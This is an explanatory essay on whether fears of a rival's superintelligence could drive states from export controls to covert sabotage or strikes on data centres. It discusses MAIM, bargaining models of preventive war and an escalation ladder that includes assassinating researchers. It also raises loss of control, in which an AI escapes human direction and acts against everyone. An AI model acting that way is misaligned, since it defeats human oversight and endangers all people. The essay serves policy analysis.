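# Would high stakes in AI push enforcement from sanctions to sabotage or preventive force?

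## What lies between sanctions and force, and who would enforce what?

Governments have long tried to keep dangerous technologies from one another, mostly by restricting trade and occasionally by sabotage or bombing. The United States already limits sales of its best artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Some American strategists have begun to ask what a government would do if such limits failed and a rival came close to building an AI system that could determine who dominates, or whether anyone survives. They disagree over whether such stakes would drive a state beyond economic pressure to sabotage and open attack. Sanctions researchers call the state applying the pressure the sender and the state under pressure the target.

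### Four kinds of measure

Economic coercion is the use of sanctions, export controls and supply cut-offs to change or limit what another state does. In July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The freeze soon ended the American oil sales that Japan's navy and industry depended on.

In covert sabotage, a state disrupts another state's project and hides its part in doing so. In July 1916 the United States was still neutral in the First World War, and its factories were selling munitions to Britain and its allies. German agents blew up a depot at Black Tom, on the New Jersey side of New York harbour, where ammunition was waiting for shipment. A German-American claims commission did not hold Germany responsible until 1939.

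An overt cyberattack is an attack on computers or networks that the attacker admits or makes no effort to hide. In 2018 the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, announced that it had run a major cyber campaign against Islamic State and had disrupted the group's propaganda. Governments admit to cyberattacks on one another far less often. An intrusion that began as covert sabotage becomes an overt attack if the government responsible publicly claims it.

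A kinetic strike is a physical attack with missiles, bombs or drones. In April 2018, American, British and French forces fired missiles at three sites in Syria that their governments linked to chemical weapons.

The order from mild to severe is only rough. A cut-off that empties a country's fuel tanks can do more harm than a computer worm that ruins some machines. The target may also escalate. Japan, with its oil running down, attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months after the United States froze its assets.

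"Sabotage", without further qualification, covers covert action and cyberattack but not open armed attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known argument that AI will bring states to such measures, uses the word more broadly. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper coined "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) for a standoff in which rivals disable any state's bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. It calls the response "preventive sabotage", and the interventions it describes range from covert cyberattacks to "potential kinetic strikes on datacenters". A reader can therefore accept that sabotage is likely without accepting that missile strikes are.

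Any of these measures can work by punishment or by denial. Punishment attaches a penalty to a forbidden act and leaves the target to decide whether the act is still worthwhile. Denial takes away the means to carry it out. An export ban on AI chips is mostly denial, since a developer without chips cannot train a large model, whereas a threat to freeze a country's bank assets if it goes on training is punishment. The strikes on Syria mixed the two, because the three governments wanted both to destroy laboratories and stocks and to deter President Assad from another gas attack. Punishment requires a government to judge what the other government values, while denial requires it to find the chips, buildings or people the project cannot continue without and keep them out of reach for long enough.

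Uses of force also differ in timing. Pre-emptive force responds to an attack that the sender believes is imminent, while preventive force targets a threat that may arise later. The US government spoke of pre-emption when it invaded Iraq in 2003, but no Iraqi attack was imminent, and many scholars call the war preventive.

The line between preemptive and preventive attack is harder to draw with AI. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, ends in a capability that a government may or may not use. By the ordinary meaning of the words, an attack on an AI project is therefore preventive even just before the project succeeds, unless the attacker has good reason to think the new system will be used against it immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words, writing of "preventive action" by frightened leaders and of an American superintelligence project in the desert that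 would be "vulnerable to preemptive attack". The label matters because international law leaves much more room for answering an imminent attack than for forestalling a distant one.

### Two reasons to fear a rival's AI

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But the Trump administration has started calling AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) explains. When American officials announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, they mean talks about AI in general.

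A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival can resist the state that holds it. Hendrycks and colleagues call much the same thing a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance". A state with subnuclear dominance might be able to destroy a rival's power grid and water supply with an AI-built cyberweapon, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. A strategic monopoly would require a way to overcome that deterrent, such as locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or building a missile shield good enough to stop retaliation. Calling an advantage "decisive" therefore implies that AI would cancel the other side's nuclear weapons. If it would not, the state that comes second would be weaker, perhaps much weaker, but could still destroy the winner.

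Whether a lead in AI turns into power is also in dispute. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". It defines AGI as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state with AGI would still need to find valuable tasks that it could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes turning AGI into power could prove unworkable. This is a sensible check on loose talk of winning the race, but it does not fully answer the claim about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on systems that would speed up all later military invention. A government might well accept the CNAS view of AGI and still fear what comes after it.

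Two fears make the stakes look decisive. One is dominance by a rival, and the other is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction and acts against everyone, including its makers. The same data centre can raise both fears, the first if the rival's project succeeds and the second if it fails. Fear of dominance is a reason to stop the rival and press on at home, whereas fear of loss of control is a reason to stop everywhere, because a runaway American system would be no better for Americans than a runaway Chinese one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either outcome threatens the survival of the other states and so gives them a motive for sabotage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, put loss of control first. They regard it as the default outcome of building superintelligence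 in the near term, with human extinction as the likely result.

### Breaking an agreement and never having made one

The debate about force often conflates two very different situations, attacking a state accused of breaking a promise to give up a weapon and attacking one that never made such a promise. Syria promised to give up its chemical arms when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, so the three governments that struck it in 2018 could say that it had broken its word. China had made no promise to forgo nuclear weapons when the United States seriously considered crippling its nuclear programme in the early 1960s, a case that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent.

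When a state enforces an agreement, the agreement defines what counts as a violation, inspectors may establish the facts, and other parties have a stake in the outcome. The target can also end the enforcement by complying again. None of this makes bombing lawful, and the UN Security Council did not authorise the Syrian strikes. A state that tries to stop a rival that has agreed to nothing must draw the line itself and rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the rival has crossed it. It must also set its own terms for stopping, and the target will see the campaign simply as an attack.

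In the future Barnett and Scher favour, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and later use it for an agreed worldwide halt. In another, which they call "Threat of Sabotage" and liken to MAIM, AI development stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects. They rate the risk of war as low under the halt and high under the threat of sabotage, and the risk of losing control of AI as low under the halt and middling under the threat of sabotage. These ratings are the judgement of two people who openly prefer the halt, and they apply to a halt that the main powers have already joined. If one great power refused to join and the others tried to impose the halt on it, the risk of war would return. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation among the drawbacks of their plan.

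Hendrycks and colleagues are skeptical of a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. On this view, the threat has to come first, and any agreement depends on it. They also want rivals to tell each other in advance how they will respond to particular acts, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A threshold announced this way, or red line, falls somewhere between enforcing an agreement and using force without one. The target knows the rule and may even keep to it, but never consented to it, and a state that attacks over a crossed red line will probably still call the attack enforcement.

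### What binds the great powers in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, no treaty in force limits what AI systems the United States, China or Russia may build. The closest thing to a binding text is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) presents it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not aim to cap the power of new models, and it is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The register in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention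 on Artificial Intelligence* shows 21 signatures and one ratification, which the European Union made in May 2026. The United States and Britain have signed, but China and Russia are not on the list. If the convention took effect, it would create only a conference of its parties, which Portfolio notes would not be a court or have the power to impose sanctions.

Washington and Beijing have held talks and reached one spoken understanding. In September the two governments agreed to hold their dialogue on AI by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA noted that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did not say whether the channel was working yet when he outlined the plans on 10 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no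 major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese version is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It covers only the use of AI in war and does not limit what either country can build.

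Wider diplomacy produced no more that month. After Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, Chinese state media published a four-point document. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists the points as UN reform, energy supplies, officials' immunity before international courts, and the prevention of nuclear war. AI is not among them, although the three leaders did promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a summit in Barbados on 23 November by asking states "to begin discussions" on a common framework for AI risk. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Trump is unlikely to make one soon, because he opposed global rules on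 AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting four days before Guterres's appeal, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The great powers do not yet have an AI agreement to enforce. The United States is currently trying to hold back China, a rival that has agreed to no limits. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip limits again, The Straits Times reported, this time to cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts at CNAS want the government to go further in its planning and run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence to turn to sabotage and, as a last resort, possibly to strike the rival's data centres.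 Sceptics expect export controls and sanctions to remain the main tools, because force against a nuclear power is too risky.

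## Why would decisive stakes make sanctions look too weak or too slow?

A state would lose more by bombing a data centre than by banning chip sales, and the disagreement is over whether a large enough prize justifies the extra losses. The argument that it does rests on comparing expected gains, and a little algebra makes its assumptions easier to see.

### A threshold for force

Suppose a sender wants to stop a rival's AI project and has two tools, sanctions and force. Let B be the value to the sender of stopping the project, in whatever unit it uses to count its losses. Each tool has a chance p of stopping the project in time and an expected cost c, which includes the harm from anything the target does in return. The letters s and f stand for sanctions and force, so ps is the chance that sanctions work and cf is the expected cost of force. A tool is worth pB − c to the sender. Force beats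 sanctions when pf × B − cf is larger than ps × B − cs, which rearranges to

B > (cf − cs) / (pf − ps)

provided pf exceeds ps. The top of the fraction is the extra cost of force, and the bottom is the extra chance of success that the sender gets for it. If force costs more and is no likelier to work, it loses at any stakes, however high.

Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Say sanctions have a 0.2 chance of working and cost 1, while force has a 0.5 chance and costs 31. Force then costs 30 more and adds 0.3 to the chance of success, so the threshold is 30 / 0.3 = 100. Each tool is worth the following to the sender:

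| Value of stopping the project (B) | Sanctions | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | −6 |
| 100 | 19 | 19 |
| 200 | 39 | 69 |

At B = 50, the sender does better by doing nothing than by attacking. At B = 200, an attack is worth far more than sanctions, although only the stakes have changed. Force starts to beat doing nothing at B = 62 (31 / 0.5), but it doesn't beat sanctions until B = 100. A government whose stakes lie between 62 and 100 could truthfully claim that attacking is better than letting the rival go ahead, but attacking would still be a mistake because sanctions would be better.

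Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the figure of 100 is only illustrative. But in real cases too, costs matter less to the choice of tool as B grows. On this reasoning, a government that thinks its survival is at stake will care about little except which tool is most likely to work.

### Weakness and delay

The chance that sanctions work, ps, is the chance that they would stop the project given unlimited time, multiplied by the chance that, if so, they would stop it before the dangerous capability arrives. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, ps is 0.2, as in the example.

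High stakes may make sanctions less likely to work at all, because the belief that makes the sender desperate to stop a project can also make the target unwilling to give it up. Sanctions that punish succeed only if they inflict a loss greater than what the target expects to gain by continuing. A target that gives itself a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100 will stop for a penalty above 30, but if the prize is worth 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 300. Daniel Drezner's "sanctions paradox" is a related pattern, in which senders are quickest to sanction adversaries, the states least inclined to concede. Sanctions that deny the target chips fare somewhat better because they depend less on its willingness to concede, although a determined target will spend more on smuggling chips, renting them abroad and learning to make its own.

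The target's resolve weakens threats of force too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the MAIM proposal, quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The objection is that a state that halts its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. That is a fair point about slowing a rival, but it leaves open the possibility that a rival which wants the prize badly enough may go on. A more resolute target also doesn't automatically strengthen the case for attacking it. If its resolve cut ps from 0.2 to 0.1 and left pf at 0.5, the threshold would fall from 100 to 75. If it also cut pf to 0.3, the threshold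 would rise to 150.

By contrast, a target that shares the fear of losing control of AI has its own reason to stop, so it would find sanctions easier to obey. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the risks of losing control to a game-theoretic model of the AI race and finds that they could make cooperation possible.

Sanctions can take effect too late. An export ban stops the next shipment of chips, but the target can keep training models on the chips it already has. If it develops the capability before the shortage slows it down, sanctions have failed, even if they would have stopped the project two years later.

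METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Even at that rate, task length would grow about fiftyfold in two years if the trend held. METR has since corrected some recent values downwards and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model that finishes long tasks in a test does not necessarily give its owner military power. Still, if sanctions took two years to take effect, the project they targeted would by then be very different from the one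 their designers had in mind.

The most worrying case for a government considering sanctions is an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja report that one critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could run its course in days to weeks, while they say most projections put the time to superintelligence at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a government that waits for the recursion to start may be too late to stop it with either sanctions or missiles. If progress is slow enough, the laggard can catch up and the leader may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate by a researcher at an AI policy think tank. The argument that speed favors force over sanctions therefore requires progress too fast for sanctions to work but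 slow enough to leave time for an attack.

In the invented example, if faster progress halves the chance that sanctions work in time, ps falls to 0.1 and the threshold drops to 75. If sanctions become completely useless, it drops to 60, the lowest that weaker or slower sanctions can take it. A lower threshold would require force to have smaller downsides, or a better chance of working, than the example assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could easily cut off the supply of top AI hardware for months, perhaps years. They offer this as evidence that sabotage would work, but it supports export controls by the countries that make the equipment just as strongly.

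The comparison so far treats the choice as final, but a sender could impose sanctions and attack only if they fail. If an attack would be just as likely to work later, this two-step plan is worth about 94 at B = 200, against 69 for attacking at once, because sanctions add a chance of success and sometimes spare the sender the cost of force. Under the same assumption, the two-step plan is better at every value of B. Attacking at once becomes the better plan only if waiting makes the attack less likely to work. With these numbers, its chance of success would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.34 at B = 200. This could happen if the rival used the time to move its computers into hardened underground sites. The argument that sanctions are too slow therefore assumes, in part, that the opportunity to use force is about to close.

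### When the price of force rises too

The argument's most doubtful step is keeping the cost of force at 31 while the stakes grow from 50 to 200. A target that sees its AI project as the road to dominance, or as its only protection against a rival's dominance, has more reason to hit back hard when someone destroys it. Delaney considers a scenario in which China attacks American projects, and he thinks Chinese leaders may reasonably fear fierce retaliation, especially for strikes on American soil. He adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as a larger escalation than the attacker intended.

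To put this into the model, let the expected cost of force rise by k for each unit of B, starting from the same base cost of 31. Force then beats sanctions by

(pf − ps − k) × B − (31 − cs)

and the threshold rises with k. At k = 0.1 it is 150, and at k = 0.2 it is 300. At k = 0.3, which equals the gap between pf and ps, B drops out and force falls 30 short of sanctions whatever the stakes. If k is larger still, raising the stakes makes force look worse. The result needs only that the base cost of force exceeds the cost of sanctions, which is hard to deny.

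Suppose a government is certain that a rival's superintelligence would destroy it, and that an attack would raise its chance of stopping the project by 30 percentage points. If the attack also carries a 30% risk of fatal retaliation, it doesn't improve the government's odds of survival. Valuing survival more highly doesn't change this, because the attack adds as much risk to survival as it removes. If the government sees only a one in ten chance that the rival's success would be fatal, a 3% risk of fatal retaliation is enough to cancel the gain. Claims that the stakes are infinite, or that a state would do anything to survive, leave out this comparison.

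Someone who expects escalation can reply that k may be small. A cyberattack that ruins a training run will probably provoke less than a missile, particularly if the victim can't prove who did it, and the victim also fears a wider war. If China expected to lose everything and attacked, Delaney puts the chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war at about 60%, an estimate he acknowledges is a guess. The remaining 40% chance of facing a defiant superpower is a substantial risk, although defiance can stop well short of nuclear war. The value of k therefore depends heavily on the kind of attack the sender chooses, and high stakes may justify covert sabotage long before they justify open strikes, if they ever do.

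The simple threshold also understates the case for economic pressure because it gives the sender only one kind of sanction, with a fixed cost of 1. A government willing to accept a cost of 31 for an attack should also be willing to impose a harsher embargo, even if it hurts its own chip makers and invites the target to cut off minerals in return. Say such an embargo costs 10 and has a 0.35 chance of working. It beats the mild sanctions once B passes 60, and force beats it only once B passes 140, which raises the threshold for force by 40%. Higher stakes can therefore lead a state to harsher sanctions before they lead it to force.

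### Why a bargain may fail

The options considered so far all hurt the target, but a deal would usually be better for both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which political scientists still use as a starting point, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight when war destroys things they could have kept. If two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1, then each expects 0.4 from war. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4, so a theory of war has to explain why they don't agree on one.

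Fearon gives two main explanations for war. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which he calls a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds both in the AI race. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running in it, so each side may misjudge how close the other is. The essay treats the commitment problem as more severe.

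A commitment problem arises when a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, which can give a rival reason to fight now. In Fearon's model, two states divide a good worth 1 in every period, forever. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole good from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is r1 now and will be r2 from the next period, and a war reduces the declining state's payoff by w. Both states value a benefit next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit today.

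Once it has grown stronger, the rising state will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. It may promise today to be modest later, but nobody can hold it to that. The most it can do now to buy peace is to hand over the whole good for one period. Even that is not enough when

δ × r2 − r1 > w × (1 − δ)²

and the declining state then does better to attack at once.

With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the good is worth 10 over all periods. Suppose war costs the declining state 2 and the rising state's chance of winning is 0.3 now. If that chance will jump to 0.7, the rising state will later demand nine tenths of the good. Waiting is then worth 1.9 to the declining state, even if it gets everything in the first period. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, so it attacks. If the chance will rise only to 0.35, waiting on the same terms is worth 5.05, and the declining state narrowly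 prefers peace.

The states in Fearon's model agree about how strong each of them is and will be, so the war doesn't come from a misjudgement. The declining state may fight even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. By the same reasoning, Beijing could have a motive for sabotage even if it didn't believe that an American superintelligence would lead to an invasion of China. It would only need to expect that every later dispute, over Taiwan, trade or anything else, would go Washington's way. Hendrycks and Khoja make a starker claim about survival, that American assurances of peaceful use would not comfort Russia. Delaney explains why such assurances are hard to believe. Normal international pressure would have little effect on a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so it is difficult to imagine an earlier promise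 that would still bind it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a common mechanism lies behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. He also changed how the model counts the cost of war. In Fearon's version war costs a fixed sum, which matters less and less to a patient state that looks far ahead. In Powell's, war destroys a share d of everything the states are dividing. If the rival's chance of winning will rise by Δ, a patient declining state prefers to attack when

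Δ × (1 − d) > d

so if war would destroy a fifth of the good, the rival's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, it would have to rise by more than 100 points, which is impossible. On these terms no shift in power, however large, makes preventive war rational between states that can wreck each other. This is a strong argument against expecting open war over AI between nuclear powers.

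But it depends on the weaker state still being able to inflict heavy losses in a later war. The stronger state leaves it a share in peacetime because fighting would destroy things the stronger state wants. A strategic monopoly, which cancels the other side's nuclear weapons, would remove this protection. If the winner could take everything without losses, waiting would leave the loser with nothing, and even a small chance of winning a terrible war would be better. The case for preventive war rests mostly on the possibility that AI could create such a monopoly, but whether it could is unsettled. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every warhead,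 since governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks and dozens of weapons might survive any attack on them.

There are also ways to solve the commitment problem. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. He cites the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that took territory allowed others to make matching gains. An AI version might be a cap on computing power or shared access to the most capable systems. The LessWrong essay suggests building superintelligence so that it refuses to help its home country disempower others. Delaney considers a similar idea and thinks Washington may be reluctant to constrain itself that much. A rival would also have to verify that the safeguard existed and remained in place.

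The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In Fearon's example, the jump from 0.3 to 0.7 in one period leads to war. If the same rise came in steps of five points over eight periods, no single step would meet his condition, and the states could adjust their bargain along the way. Sanctions can therefore be useful if they slow the project without stopping it. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) uses a model of shifting power to show that sanctions can smooth out changes that would otherwise lead to preventive war, and discusses two cases in which senders used sanctions to destroy an adversary's military capability. The threshold model leaves out this smoothing effect because it scores sanctions only on whether they stop the project.

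They also argue, according to the summary in Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, that moderate sanctions lower the chance of war, while weak or very destructive ones can raise it. Monteiro and Debs (2018) reach a related result in *An Economic Theory of War*. In their model, a strong state fears a weaker one's growth and tries to constrain it, and the weaker state may then prefer to declare war, even if it is rising. Heavier sanctions may be the sensible response to higher stakes, but the state imposing them cannot assume they will avoid war.

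### When leaders may be wrong about the stakes

The quantities in these models are leaders' beliefs, and no belief about superintelligence rests on experience. This uncertainty doesn't necessarily lower the stakes. A leader who sees a one in ten chance that stopping a project is worth 1,000, and thinks it otherwise worth nothing, faces an expected B of 100, the threshold in the first example. In the formal model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), too, the most dangerous shifts in power are the less probable but more extreme ones. That result is theoretical, because the article's historical evidence concerns its other finding, about interest rates on government debt.

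Uncertainty about whether AI would be decisive matters much more when war would be ruinous. Suppose, in Powell's version of the bargaining model, that two patient states are evenly matched and that the rival's AI will either give it a costless and total victory or change nothing. If war would destroy a fifth of what the states are dividing, the worried state does better to attack once it puts the chance of the rival's total victory above one in three. If war would destroy nine tenths, it has to be about 95% sure. These figures assume that the worried state keeps the gains from peace in the meantime. A state in a worse bargaining position would attack at a lower probability. Even so, a state could suspect that superintelligence would be decisive and still be far from sure enough to risk a nuclear war.

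A leader can lose by misjudging B in either direction. In the first example, a leader who believes B is 200 when it is really 50 chooses force and gets −6, where sanctions would have brought 9. A leader who makes the opposite mistake chooses sanctions and gets 39, where force would have brought 69. Underestimating B looks worse only because the example treats the cost of force as known. If that cost turned out to be 131, an attack at B = 200 would bring −31 where sanctions would have brought 39, a loss of 70. A government that is confident but wrong about B may well be just as confident and wrong about the cost of force.

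The two sides can also disagree about the stakes. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that the current type of AI model will grow into superintelligence. If they stayed sceptical while Washington became convinced, Beijing might be fairly willing to give up some computing power, which favours sanctions, but it would see a strike on a data centre as an unprovoked attack on ordinary industry.

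Better information wouldn't always make war less likely. Powell points to the 1930s, when uncertainty about Hitler's aims encouraged Britain to make concessions. Britain went to war as it became more confident that it faced an adversary it would rather fight than satisfy. Intelligence about a rival's AI project could likewise make a state more willing to use force if it confirmed its worst fears.

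*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the variables behind preventive war and applies it to AGI. A RAND paper on the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that preventive attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Import AI points out that government advisers who convince a leader that powerful AI is coming may also convince that leader to attack.

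A government that believes the stakes are decisive may still not act on that belief. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by six months or more through sabotage or attack. The chance of both is therefore about 42%, and his estimate falls to about 25% if the United States must also back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but he finds the strategic logic strong and still sees a 40% chance that a government convinced of the danger will not cause such a delay.

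Governments can also reduce the stakes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the dangers of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. In the threshold model, this lowers B. If a government would lose 80 instead of 200 by coming second, sanctions would be worth 15 to it and an attack 9.

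## What does "mutual assured AI malfunction" propose?

Frelinger and Mueller want to reduce what a country would lose by coming second, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a great power would accept second place. They hope mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) will turn the sabotage they expect into a stable standoff. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of nuclear strategy, in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it.

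### Two threats with one answer

The argument begins with the fear that a rival will become dominant or lose control of its AI. Either outcome threatens other states' survival, so they can act without deciding which is more likely. A government that dismisses runaway AI as science fiction could still decide to act because it fears the rival's dominance.

This reasoning works only if success would bring something close to total power. Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that it would in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with uneven progress across fields and years between a discovery and the products or weapons that use it. On that view, no single moment would give one state the chance to dominate the others.

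Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state with fully automated AI research could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who have written about such a speed-up. The hopes of company leaders are weak evidence that a recursion would work, but they are better evidence of what a rival government will hear, and that government would act on what it believes.

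The other main premise is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja note that a leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that security at most AI companies is lax, and that fixing it would take effort away from the race. The argument requires only that rivals believe sabotage might stop a determined state, whether or not it could.

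Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states' motives and means make sabotage the default, even without a treaty. A state that bids for a monopoly should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Critics object that governments may lack the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies and military hackers already study rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job, even when little is at stake. This is persuasive about espionage and preparation, but political leaders would have to order a major attack, and they have much more to weigh.

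Hendrycks uses the same reasoning to warn Washington against a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), the post that announced the paper, he writes that rivals would easily find the programme's data centres, and that many of the researchers it needed would have family in rival countries or fail to get security clearance.

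### The ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping a project on an escalation ladder, from least to most severe. A state has to cross a threshold to reach each higher rung.

| Rung | What a state might do | Threshold it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what a rival's AI developers are building | None that states don't already cross |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run | From watching to interfering |
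| Overt cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power | From hidden to open action |
| Kinetic strike | Fire missiles at a data centre | From cyberattack to armed attack |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten or attack assets unrelated to AI | From the AI project to the country as a whole |

The lower thresholds on the ladder are easier to cross because they are much closer to what governments already do. States hack each other all the time, but Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think that strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to develop better cyberattacks to avoid having to use them.

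Delaney's longer list, which draws partly on the paper, adds frequent assassinations of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the harsher methods than the milder ones.

An escalation ladder gives the target chances to back down. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know whether milder methods will work, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from MIRI, the institute where Barnett and Scher work. But MIRI points out that the top rung shifts the threat from denial (spoiling a training run) to punishment (attacking assets unrelated to AI), which it considers more dangerous.

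The ladder also needs a trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja name the recursion as a red line because they think a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors would clearly justify disruption. They don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The analogy is reasonable support for the idea that vague red lines can deter, but a blackout is obvious, while a rival may not be able to tell from outside when AI-assisted research has become fully automatic.

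### How the standoff is supposed to stay stable

The proposals are meant to make sabotage unnecessary or, failing that, to keep it limited. If rivals know the escalation ladder in advance, they are less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the opening of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

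They also want states to let rivals see more of what happens inside data centres. A state that can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service has less reason to attack the chatbot. Inspections would help, but no state wants foreign inspectors reading its code. Hendrycks suggests that an AI could inspect the code instead and report only whether the project complies. This is still speculative, and he calls for more technical work on it. Another proposal is joint off-switches, which would let governments halt a project by agreed means instead of attacking it.

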